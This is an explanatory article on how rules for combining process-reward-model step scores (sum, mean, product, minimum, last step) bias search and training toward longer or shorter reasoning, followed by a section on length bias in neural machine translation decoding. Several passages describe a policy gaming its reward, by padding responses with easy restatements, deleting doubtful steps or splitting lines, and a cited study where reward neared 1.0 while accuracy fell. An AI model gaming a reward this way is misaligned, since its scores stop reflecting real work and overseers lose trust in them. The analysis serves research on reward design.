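# How Adding Up or Averaging Step Scores in Search Shapes What Language Models Learn

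## How search turns step scores into training data

Large language models work through multi-step problems by writing out their reasoning until they reach an answer. They sample their words at random, so a model given the same problem twice will usually write two different solutions, and one may be right and the other wrong. Search uses this variation by having the model write many full or partial solutions, scoring each one step by step with a second model, and keeping those that score best. Developers can give the resulting solutions to a user, and can also train the model on them so that it learns to write such solutions without search.

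Each step gets its own score, but selection compares whole solutions, so a formula has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. It may add, average or multiply them, or take the lowest or the last. Solutions vary in how many steps they have, so the formula also determines how length affects a solution's ranking, even if nobody considered length when choosing it. Two pipelines with identical step scores can therefore teach a model different habits if they combine the scores differently.

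### One problem through the pipeline

The *policy* is the model that writes the solutions and whose weights are changed by training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever maps a situation to an action. A *response* is one complete answer to a prompt, and a *step* is a piece of a response that gets its own score. Pipelines divide responses into steps in different ways. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained OpenAI's policy to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split responses at blank lines. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, counted each sentence as a step.

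The scorer is a *process reward model* (PRM): a model that reads the problem and the response and returns a number for each step, usually between 0 and 1. (An outcome reward model, the older design, returns one number for the whole response.)

Suppose the prompt is "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she keep?" The policy writes three responses, and the PRM returns the scores in brackets.

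| Response | Steps and step scores |
|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48 (0.90). 48 − 9 = 39, so she keeps 39 (0.90). |
| B | Each box holds 12 pencils (0.98). 4 × 12 = 48 (0.90). Maya gives away 9 pencils (0.98). 48 − 9 = 39, so she keeps 39 (0.90). |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48 (0.90). 48 − 9 = 41 (0.20). She keeps 41 (0.30). |

A and B contain the same reasoning, but B also restates two facts from the problem. These restatements score well because they are true and easy to check.

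At this point the pipeline has two scores for response A, four for B and three for C. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the scoring as a function from a response of *k* steps to a vector of *k* scores. An *aggregation rule* reduces that vector to a single number. If the rule adds the scores, A gets 1.80, B gets 3.76 and C gets 1.40, and the pipeline selects B. If it multiplies them, A gets 0.81, B about 0.78 and C about 0.05, and the pipeline selects A. If it takes the lowest score, A and B tie at 0.90.

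The final step is the training update, which makes the policy more likely to write responses like the selected one. If B is selected, the policy becomes more likely to open by restating the problem, whereas training on A makes it more likely to go straight to the multiplication. A single prompt has almost no effect, but the pipeline runs over thousands of prompts, and the rule favors the same kind of response whenever a similar pair appears. Checking whether the final answer is correct would not reveal the difference, since both responses end in 39.

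### What a step score measures

A *correctness score* estimates whether a step is right, while a *value score* estimates the chance of reaching a right final answer from that step. Both kinds of scorer are called PRMs and return numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

Lightman and colleagues built the first kind. Human labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions, and the PRM learned to predict the labels. Training covered each solution only up to its first mistake, so a step's score approximates the probability that the step is right given that the earlier ones were. Lightman and colleagues justified multiplying the scores on this basis, since the product then gives the probability that every step is right.

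*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels, which are expensive, by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, the researchers had a model finish the solution from that step eight times and compared the final answers with the known one. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that were correct, and the "hard" label is 1 if any completion was correct and 0 otherwise.

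A step's correctness and its value can differ even in the pencil problem. The step "48 − 9 = 41" is wrong, so its correctness is 0. Yet if one completion in eight corrects the error and reaches the right answer, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. The step "4 × 12 = 48" is correct, but its value is only about 0.5 if the model writing the completions gets the subtraction wrong half the time.

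A value score already forecasts the outcome of the entire response, so multiplying the scores of several steps counts the same doubt more than once. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained their PRM on completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, and treated its scores as value estimates. They used the last step's score for the whole response, which worked better in their tests than the product or the minimum of the step scores.

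The Qwen team's experiments suggest that the source of the labels changes what a PRM is good at. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with labels from completions and another on 264,000 samples with human labels. The completion-based PRM was slightly better at choosing the best of eight responses, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step in a solution, it was far worse, with an average F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 40.1 against 56.5. A scorer can evidently be decent at picking right answers but poor at telling which steps are sound. The two training sets contained different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But when the team kept the 860,000 solutions and had a large language model judge each step instead, the ProcessBench score rose from 40.1 to 46.5.

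### Three kinds of search

*Best-of-N selection* is the simplest search method. The policy writes N complete responses, the PRM scores every step, and the aggregation rule combines each response's step scores into one number. The search then selects the response with the highest number. The pencil example used N = 3, the Qwen team used N = 8, and Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860. The policy writes the responses without using the PRM's scores, and the rule is applied only once, after all the responses are finished.

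*Beam search* uses the scorer earlier, on unfinished responses. In the version of Snell and colleagues, the policy samples N first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The policy then samples M possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the number of partial responses back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed. With N = 4 and M = 2, the search keeps two of four first steps for the pencil problem, and the policy samples two next steps for each. Beam search therefore needs one number for every unfinished response in each round, and one for every finished response to choose among them at the end. Snell and colleagues used the newest step's score in each round, which works because a value score already covers everything before it. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* used the same method with openly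 available models. The method is still in use. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that PRM-guided search brought a model with 3 billion parameters to roughly the accuracy of one with 32 billion on three mathematics datasets.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), best known from the Go program AlphaGo, grows a tree in which each node is a partial response. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four phases that repeat many times. The search walks down from the root, preferring branches with a high estimated value or few visits. At the end of the branch, the policy samples new next steps. The search then continues quickly from there to estimate how well the branch will turn out. Finally, it uses that estimate to update the earlier nodes, which changes which branch the next walk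 will favor. MCTS needs a score for a partial response in every repetition, and often another score to rank finished responses. The rule for adding or averaging step scores can be part of how the partial response's score is calculated. In ReST-MCTS*, the value of a partial response is the value one step earlier plus a weighted reward for the newest step, with weights that keep the running total between 0 and 1.

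The aggregation rule has more influence in beam search and MCTS than in best-of-N, where it is used only to select among finished responses. Beam search and MCTS also use it to select which partial responses the policy continues.

### From a selected response to a changed policy

Wei and colleagues distinguish two uses of a reward. During search, it guides the work on a single problem, and the program then discards it. During training, it changes the model's weights, and the change carries over to every later prompt. When a model is trained on search results, the reward that guided the search also influences the weights. There are three common ways to do this training.

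One way to turn search results into training data is to fine-tune on the selected responses, which means continuing ordinary training with them as the text to imitate. ReST-MCTS* runs its tree search, discards unfinished branches, keeps the responses whose final answer matches the known one, and fine-tunes the policy on those. The tree also supplies new training data for the PRM, and then the cycle repeats. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this closed loop as the general pattern of the field. The loop can carry a preference for longer or shorter responses from one round into the next. The answer check does not prevent this, because responses A and B would both pass.

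A second use of search results is preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, as the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) explains. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) takes pairs of better and worse steps from a search tree, updates the policy with DPO, and searches again with the updated policy. This training reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one. If an additive rule put B above A in the pencil example, they would differ only by two restatements, so restating is all the policy could learn from that pair.

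Reinforcement learning, the third use, does not require a separate selection stage. The policy generates responses, and the update makes those with higher rewards more likely. When the reward is the aggregated score, the aggregation rule is part of the training objective. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, compares eight attempts at the same goal and includes the average of the step scores in each attempt's reward. It uses the average rather than the sum so that an attempt gets no extra reward for taking more steps.

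Other pipelines add up step scores implicitly. Wang and colleagues gave the policy a reward after each step and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that maximizes the total reward over a response. The accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning on filtered samples and 81.8% for PPO with an outcome reward. So training on summed step rewards can work well, though we can't tell from accuracy alone how the length of the responses changed.

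### Identical scores, different selections

Published pipelines combine step scores in different ways. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, and called the need for a single score "an important but straightforward detail". Wang and colleagues took the minimum step score when ranking responses. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on models that reason about images, uses the geometric mean, which is the product corrected for the number of steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, describes the sum and the mean as the typical choices in both search and reinforcement learning.

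Developers who do compare rules tend to compare accuracy, and the differences are often so small that the choice looks harmless. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) chose the last step's score after best-of-8 tests. That rule averaged 40.7% with one policy and 24.7% with another, against 40.6% and 23.7% for the product of the step scores.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared two rules for selecting a response, the product of its step scores and their geometric mean. Both rules were applied to the same pool of 32 responses per problem, with fixed step scores from a Qwen PRM, for 500 problems from GSM8K and 500 from the harder MATH benchmark. Accuracy was nearly identical, with 447 right answers under either rule on GSM8K and 372 against 369 on MATH. However, the rules selected different responses on 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, and in most of those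 cases (107 and 149) both responses had the right answer. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects accuracy here, but it would change the text in a fine-tuning set for about a quarter of the GSM8K problems and more than two fifths of the MATH ones. Zheng did not train on the selected responses, so the experiment does not show how much a policy would change.

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a PRM to train a model on multiple-choice medical questions, and compares the minimum of the step scores with their mean under otherwise identical settings. With the minimum, accuracy rose and stayed above that of the untrained model. With the mean, the reward rose almost to its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it started. The paper's explanation is that extra high-scoring steps dilute a bad one in an average, so the policy can raise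 its reward without repairing its weakest reasoning, whereas a minimum can never exceed the worst step's score. The loss of accuracy is small and comes from one dataset, but the mismatch between a nearly perfect reward and slightly lower accuracy is harder to dismiss.

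## What each aggregation rule does to long and short responses

Aggregation rules differ little in accuracy tests, but their formulas treat length very differently. A response with *n* steps has scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each between 0 and 1. The table lists seven rules and shows how each result changes when the response gains one more step with score *r*.

| Rule | Formula | Effect of one more step with score *r* |
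|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | Rises by *r* |
| Mean | Sum ÷ *n* | Rises if *r* is above the current mean, falls if below |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | Falls whenever *r* is below 1 |
| Geometric mean | *n*th root of the product | Rises if *r* is above the current geometric mean, falls if below |
| Minimum | Lowest score | Falls if *r* is a new low, otherwise stays the same |
| Maximum | Highest score | Rises if *r* is a new high, otherwise stays the same |
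| Last step | sₙ | Becomes *r* |

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* lists the last step, the product and the minimum as the common choices for ranking responses, while Zeng and colleagues use the minimum, the last step and the mean. The sum is more common in reinforcement learning.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ. A logarithm grows whenever its input grows, so the product and the sum rank responses in the same order. They behave differently in weighted voting, which *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also tested. This method adds up the aggregated scores of all responses that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Each additional response raises its answer's total if the scores are products, which are positive, but would lower it if they are sums of logarithms, because the logarithm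 of a number below 1 is negative.

### Adding a step

Adding a step with score *r* to a response of *n* steps changes its mean score *m* by (*r* − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1). A step that scores 0.95 therefore raises a mean of 0.85 by 0.033 in a two-step response but by only 0.005 in a twenty-step one. Padding a response with steps that score *r* can move its mean toward *r* but never past it.

A filler step can raise or lower the mean depending on how the scorer treats neutral steps. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. Suppose a restatement gets 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the mean so far is 0.85. The restatement scores 0.95 and raises the mean if neutral counts as positive, as Lightman and colleagues chose, but scores 0.60 and lowers the mean if neutral counts as negative.

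Under the product rule, each step lowers the total score unless the scorer is certain of it. Lightman and colleagues noted that this creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps". The size of this bias depends on the step scores. Ten more steps at 0.99 reduce the product by about 10%, while ten more at 0.90 reduce it by 65%.

Under the minimum, padding doesn't change a response's score as long as it scores above the weakest step, but no added step can raise the score. The maximum has the opposite flaw, since later mistakes can't lower it. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) tried the maximum as a reward because one decisively good step might be enough for a solution. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that it selected poorly, and explains that one good step can't make up for errors elsewhere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem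 Solving Through a Verifier*, got good results with the maximum, but their scorer learned from completions and tended to give early steps low scores. The highest score then usually comes late in the response, so the maximum behaves much like the last-step rule.

Taking the maximum also makes more sense when the score measures something bad. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores each step for validity and redundancy, then takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy across the steps. Adding a step can't improve either result. A perfectly valid restatement leaves the lowest validity unchanged but can raise the highest redundancy.

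The last-step rule uses only the final score, which is dangerous with correctness scores and reasonable with value scores. Zhang and colleagues advise against both the minimum and the product when scores come from completions. For example, a response to the pencil problem might include "48 − 9 = 41" and later correct the result to 39. Its value might be 0.125 after the mistake and 1.0 after the correction. The minimum would still rank the response by the 0.125.

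Most of these rules give the same score wherever the additional step goes. *Grounding the Score* tested an exception, which divides the position of the first wrong step by the number of steps. A four-step response whose first error is in step two scores 2/4, or 0.50. Adding four correct restatements before the error raises the score to 6/8, or 0.75, while adding them after it lowers the score to 2/8, or 0.25.

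### A padded response and a short one

Consider three responses to one problem. Response A has three steps, which score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95. Response B has the same three steps, followed by three more that score 0.95 each but contribute nothing to the solution. Response C has two steps, which score 0.85 each.

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 5.45 | 1.70 | B |
| Mean | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.850 | B |
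| Product | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.723 | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.858 | 0.903 | 0.850 | B |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | C |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | A and B tie |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | A and B tie |

B scores higher than A under the sum, the mean and the geometric mean, although both contain the same reasoning. Averaging only partly corrects a preference for length, though people often treat it as the cure. Adding a step with a positive score no longer automatically raises the response's score, but adding one that scores above the average still does, and easy steps tend to score above average.

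The rules differ in how much padding a wrong response needs to outscore a correct one. In the pencil problem, the wrong response had step scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30, and the correct response had two steps scored 0.90 each. Under the sum, adding one restatement with a score of 0.98 raises the wrong response from 1.40 to 2.38, above the correct response's 1.80. The mean requires 17 such restatements and the geometric mean requires 31. Under the product or the minimum, no amount of restatement is enough. Under the last-step rule, one is enough if the scorer judges the last line in isolation. A good value score would stay low, because the error still makes a correct final answer unlikely.

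The rules that resist padding can reward removing a step. If A loses its 0.70 step and the other scores stay the same, its product rises from 0.632 to 0.903, its minimum from 0.70 to 0.95 and its mean from 0.867 to 0.95, and only its sum falls. A then beats C under the product, minimum and mean, even if the missing step was the one that made the argument valid.

Zheng worked out how deleting a step changes a response's score under several rules. Deleting a step with score *s* raises the logarithm of the product by −log *s*, which is positive for every score below 1. The deletion raises the geometric mean only if *s* was below that mean, and the minimum only if *s* was the sole lowest score. In Zheng's example, deleting 0.7 from the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 raises the product by 42.9% and the geometric mean by 5.4%.

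Those figures assume that deleting a step leaves the other scores unchanged. But a PRM rescores the shortened response, and the missing step may affect the remaining scores. The log-product therefore changes by −log *s* plus the total change in the other log-scores. In A, the two remaining steps would each have to drop from 0.95 to about 0.79 to cancel the gain. Zheng rescored real edited responses with seven scorers on two datasets. In all 14 combinations, a deletion changed the selected response more often under the product than under the geometric mean, though the difference was less than a percentage point for a Qwen scorer on GSM8K.

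Zheng generalizes the product and the geometric mean by dividing the sum of the log-scores by *n* to the power α, a form of length normalization. Setting α to 0 gives the same ranking as the product, and setting it to 1 gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. In the example, C ranks first when α is below about 0.58, and B ranks first when it is higher. If all the responses in a pool have the same number of steps, α doesn't affect the ranking.

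### The sign of the scores

Summing step scores rewards longer responses when the scores are positive, because each step raises the total, and shorter responses when they are negative, because each step lowers the total. This happens even when the positive and negative scores reflect the same judgment of the steps.

Subtracting a constant *c* from every step score can change which response has the highest total, even though it only moves the zero point. The total becomes *n* × (mean − *c*), and an extra step raises it only if that step's original score is above *c*. With *c* = 0.5, the example totals are 1.10 for A, 2.45 for B and 0.70 for C, so B still leads. With *c* = 1, every step score is negative, the totals are −0.40, −0.55 and −0.30, and C leads. The lead switches from B to C at *c* = 0.9375. Ranking by the mean is unaffected, because every response's mean falls by the same amount.

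The product is the familiar case of negative step scores, since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Wang and colleagues compare it with a sum of logits, where a step with probability *p* contributes log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A logit is zero at *p* = 0.5, positive above and negative below. A step of 0.95 therefore subtracts 0.05 from a sum of log-probabilities but adds 2.94 to a sum of logits. In the example, C beats B on the sum of log-probabilities (−0.33 to −0.61) but loses on the sum of logits (3.47 to 15.57).

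Wang and colleagues found that, with their completion-trained scorer, summing logits selected better solutions than summing log-probabilities, which they say "naturally penalizes long solutions". Their rule of thumb is that such scorers work best with formulas that emphasize high scores. That may well be right, but switching from log-probabilities to logits also replaces a penalty for each additional step with a bonus for each step scored above 0.5. Sun and colleagues list a version that averages the logits, which still emphasizes high-scoring steps but doesn't add a bonus for each one.

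Negative scores cause a different problem for products, because two bad steps at −0.8 multiply to 0.64, which looks like the score of a decent response. *Grounding the Score* maps its step rewards from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1 before taking the geometric mean. The method pushes a step's reward toward 0 when the step relies on a doubtful reading of the image. A reward of 0 would not change a sum, but the mapping turns it into 0.5, which lowers the score of any response whose other steps have a geometric mean above 0.5.

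*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step for how far it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above the highest level any earlier step reached, so a score of zero means no progress. A step that restates earlier work usually scores zero and adds nothing to a sum. The same zero would lower a mean and reduce a product to zero, so a score designed for one aggregation rule can fail badly under another.

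### Short responses vary more

The comparisons so far have mostly been between a response and a longer or shorter version of itself. In a real pool, the policy generates each response separately, and length matters even if no step is padding and long responses are just as good as short ones.

Suppose all step scores are independent and come from the same distribution, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean of *n* scores then has a standard deviation of 0.2 ÷ √*n*, which is 0.10 for four steps and 0.05 for sixteen. The table gives the average result under each rule, plus or minus one standard deviation. The figures for the minimum assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

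| Rule | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |
| Sum | 2.80 ± 0.40 | 11.20 ± 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.35 ± 0.11 |
| Last step | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.70 ± 0.20 |

Under the mean, neither length has an advantage on average, but selection keeps only the top of the pool, which favors short responses. Suppose a pool has 100 responses, half with four steps and half with sixteen. If their means follow bell curves, the best short response will have a mean of about 0.92 and the best long one about 0.81, and a short response will rank first about 99% of the time. In a pool of eight, with four of each length, a short response ranks first about 74% of the time. The effect is weaker when typical scores are already close to 1, because even a lucky short response can then score only slightly higher than the others.

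*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the same mistake in American education. Foundations spent heavily on small schools, partly because they were unusually common among the best performers. In fifth-grade test results from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, the smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the top 50. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest, and overall, size made almost no difference to scores. Best-of-N selection discards the lowest-scoring responses, so anyone who looks only at the selected ones sees the equivalent of the top schools but not the bottom ones.

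The minimum favors short responses more directly, because the lowest score is lower on average when there are more steps. If each step has a 90% chance of scoring above 0.5, a four-step response has a 66% chance of scoring above 0.5 on every step, while a sixteen-step response has only a 19% chance. Long responses are therefore penalized even if every step is equally good. This penalty may be fair if each step is a separate chance to make a mistake, but it is unfair if the low scores are just noise in the scorer.

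Under the sum, long responses score 8.4 points higher on average, a gap much larger than the standard deviations, which are below 1. Subtracting the overall average of 0.7 from every step score makes the totals average zero for both lengths. The highest totals still come mostly from long responses, because long totals have a standard deviation of 0.80 and short ones 0.40. Dividing the centered sum by *n* gives the mean again, and the highest scores come mostly from short responses. Dividing by √*n* gives both lengths a standard deviation of 0.2, so neither has more extreme scores.

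Step scores are unlikely to be independent, because a PRM reads the earlier steps before it scores a new one, and successive value scores are forecasts of the same final answer. If any two scores in a response have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.14 for four steps and 0.12 for sixteen, so short responses keep only a small advantage. The standard deviation of the sum becomes 0.55 for four steps and 1.88 for sixteen, which widens the gap in favor of long responses. The minimum falls more slowly with length, because correlated steps give fewer separate chances of a low score. If all the steps of a response get the same score, only the sum and the product still depend on length.

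The relevant correlation is between the step scores of one response, measured relative to other responses to the same prompt. A hard problem may lower the scores of all responses, short and long alike, which makes step scores look highly correlated across a dataset but doesn't affect which response ranks highest.

### Splitting one step into two

All of these calculations take the number of steps as given, but adding a line break can change that number even when the words stay the same. Suppose the policy writes A's middle step, which scores 0.70, as two lines instead of one. The result depends on how the scorer rates the halves, and there are three simple possibilities. It might give each half the original 0.70. It might treat the score as a probability and give each half about 0.84, so that they multiply to 0.70. Or it might treat the score as an amount of progress and give each half 0.35,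 so that they add up to 0.70.

| Rule | A unsplit | Halves of 0.70 | Halves of 0.84 | Halves of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 3.30 | 3.57 | 2.60 |
| Mean | 0.867 | 0.825 | 0.893 | 0.650 |
| Product | 0.632 | 0.442 | 0.632 | 0.111 |
| Geometric mean | 0.858 | 0.815 | 0.892 | 0.577 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The maximum stays at 0.95 throughout. The last-step rule's result doesn't change either, because the split is in the middle. If the final step were split, the result would depend on the score of its second half.

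If both halves of a split step keep its score, the sum rises by that score, and the product shrinks because it is multiplied by that score again. The mean and the geometric mean move toward the score because the step now counts twice. This can reverse a ranking. One more line break lowers A's mean from 0.867 to 0.825, which puts it below C's 0.850. Splitting one of the 0.95 steps instead would have raised A's mean. A policy can therefore raise its mean by spreading easy work over many lines and putting doubtful work into one.

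If scores behave like probabilities, as those of Lightman and colleagues are meant to, the product stays at 0.632 however finely the policy divides its reasoning. Splitting one of the three steps in two raises the geometric mean, because the same sum of log scores is spread over four steps. It also raises the minimum, because each half is more likely to be correct than the whole step.

Summing step scores is consistent when the scores measure amounts. The progress reward in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this by measuring how much the model's confidence in the answer rises. If splitting one line into two leaves the total rise unchanged, the two rewards add up to the original one. Dividing that total by the number of steps would lower the response's reward just for showing its work on separate lines.

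## Length bias in machine translation decoding and its corrections

Machine translation researchers encountered problems with adding up scores years before anyone trained a process reward model. A neural translation system writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning each possible next token a probability based on the source sentence and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. *Decoding* means searching for the translation with the highest sum. Log-probabilities are negative, so each additional token lowers the sum, and a translation can score higher just because it is shorter.

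Suppose the correct translation of a sentence has fifteen words, and the system gives each word a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.035. The system ends a translation by writing an end marker, which has some probability at every position. If the marker comes first, the translation is empty, and its score is the marker's probability at that position. The empty translation scores higher than the correct one if that probability exceeds 0.035. For a thirty-word translation, it only has to exceed about 0.001, even though the system still gives each word a probability of 0.8.

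Length bias is older than neural networks. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, describe how earlier statistical systems controlled length. One model scored the target length given the source length. Another predicted how many target words each source word would produce, and phrase-based systems could stop only after translating every part of the source. Even with these controls, designers had to add a bonus for each output word. Neural systems have no such controls and must learn when to write the end marker. Some do learn this. Shi and colleagues describe a unit in one network whose value falls while the network reads the source and rises again while it writes. The end marker's probability jumps as the value returns to zero.

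### Label bias and the score budget

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, blame the short outputs on *label bias*. At every position, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the system can only divide the probability it gave to the beginning of a translation among the possible continuations. It can't reduce that total later, even if the beginning turns out to be a mistake.

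Their example is a toy system that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word, without seeing the second word when it translates the first. It gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. Its vocabulary has four English words for *hélicoptère*: helicopter, chopper, whirlybird and autogyro. The first three follow "a" and split its 0.6 equally, so each translation gets 0.2, while "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4. The system therefore chooses "an autogyro", even though it gave "a" the higher probability, because "an" has only one possible continuation.

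The end marker is the extreme case, since nothing can follow it. An empty translation keeps all the probability of its one token, while the probability of a real first word is divided among all the sentences that start with it. Murray and Chiang call the resulting limit a budget. For the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", their system gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000, so no translation with a lower total could come first. This score was in effect a prediction, made before any word was generated, of how improbable the full sentence would be. It was a poor prediction, since the correct translation had used up the budget by its third token.

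In practice, the system would still have produced a sentence, because beam search drops most candidates early. In translation, beam search keeps the *k* best partial translations after each token, rather than after each reasoning step. The end marker ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens of this sentence, so any beam narrower than 622 discards the empty translation at the first token, before the correct translation's score has fallen below it.

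### Wider beams, shorter translations

Widening the beam can make translations shorter and worse, even though a wider beam examines more candidates and older phrase-based systems worked well with beams of 100 to 500. Murray and Chiang tested beam sizes on a Russian–English system trained on about a million sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. When they widened the beam from 10 to 1000, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, the output shrank from 0.90 to 0.31 of the reference length, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

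BLEU somewhat exaggerates the damage because its brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 1/*r*) when the output is only a fraction *r* of the reference length. This factor is 0.89 when *r* is 0.90 and 0.11 when *r* is 0.31. That change alone would lower the score from 24.9 to about 3.0, so the words that the wide beam produced, though far too few, matched the reference at least as well as before. METEOR, another measure of overlap with the reference, also fell, from 30.9 to 12.8. On sentences of ten words or fewer, the wide beam lowered BLEU by less than 2 points.

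*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gives two reasons why translations get shorter as the beam widens. A wider beam includes less likely tokens, so end markers appear in it earlier and it produces more short candidates. Shorter candidates also tend to have higher total scores, so the final choice favors the shortest ones. In the paper's Chinese–English system, translation quality began to fall once the beam was wider than 3.

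The size of the decline varied by language pair. Murray and Chiang's German–English system, which had the most training data, lost 1.4 BLEU points between beams of 10 and 75. Their French–English system, which had little data, lost 10.6 points between beams of 10 and 200. The English–French system used the same data in the other direction but lost only 1.5 points, because its output was slightly too long to begin with.

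### What exact search found

Beam search can miss the translation that a model scores highest, because it never scores most of the possible translations. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is guaranteed to find it. The search builds translations token by token and drops a partial translation once its total score falls below that of the best finished one. This is safe only because every added token lowers the total, so a partial translation that has fallen behind can't catch up.

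They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model. For 51.8% of them, the model's best-scoring translation was the empty one.

| Search | Empty outputs | Best-scoring output missed | Length relative to reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| Beam of 10 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Greedy (beam of 1) | 0.0% | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |

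Beam search with a beam of 10 failed to find the model's highest-scoring output for more than half the sentences, and its translations were usable because of those failures. Even a beam of 100 missed the highest-scoring output 53.6% of the time. The models' tendency to score the empty string highest stayed hidden for so long because researchers judged the models by what beam search returned, and at normal widths it almost never returned the empty string.

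Three other architectures also ranked the empty translation first, for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. This happened most often with long sentences, as expected when step scores are added up, and almost every time with sentences over 40 tokens.

Banning the empty translation didn't help much, because the model's scores favored short translations in general. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs longer than a quarter of the source, many of the top-scoring translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. When they instead required translations to be exactly as long as the reference, the top-scoring ones reached a BLEU of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences (the 48.3% of the test set on which the slower search finished). So the model's total scores rank translations well only when they are the same length.

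### Corrections to the score

All the usual corrections change how the decoder ranks translations using the model's log-probabilities, but not the model itself. Let *s* be the sum of a translation's token log-probabilities and *m* the number of tokens.

- *Length normalization* ranks translations by *s* ÷ *m*, the average log-probability per token. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean.
- *Google's exponent*, from the company's 2016 translation system, ranks them by *s* ÷ ((5 + *m*) ÷ 6)^α. With α = 0 this is the plain sum, and a larger α helps long translations more.
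- A *word reward* adds a constant for each token and ranks by *s* + γ*m*.
- A *bounded word reward* stops paying at an expected length *L*, and ranks by *s* + γ × (the smaller of *m* and *L*).

The fifteen-word sentence shows how they differ. Its full translation has 16 tokens, including the end marker, and a probability of 0.035. Suppose the other candidates are an empty translation (probability 0.05), a short one that leaves out a clause (0.06, 8 tokens) and a padded one with five needless words (0.003, 21 tokens).

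| Ranking score | Empty | Short | Full | Padded | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −3.00 | −2.81 | −3.35 | −5.81 | Short |
| Length normalization | −3.00 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.28 | Full |
| Google's exponent, α = 0.3 | −3.00 | −2.23 | −2.30 | −3.74 | Short |
| Google's exponent, α = 0.6 | −3.00 | −1.77 | −1.58 | −2.41 | Full |
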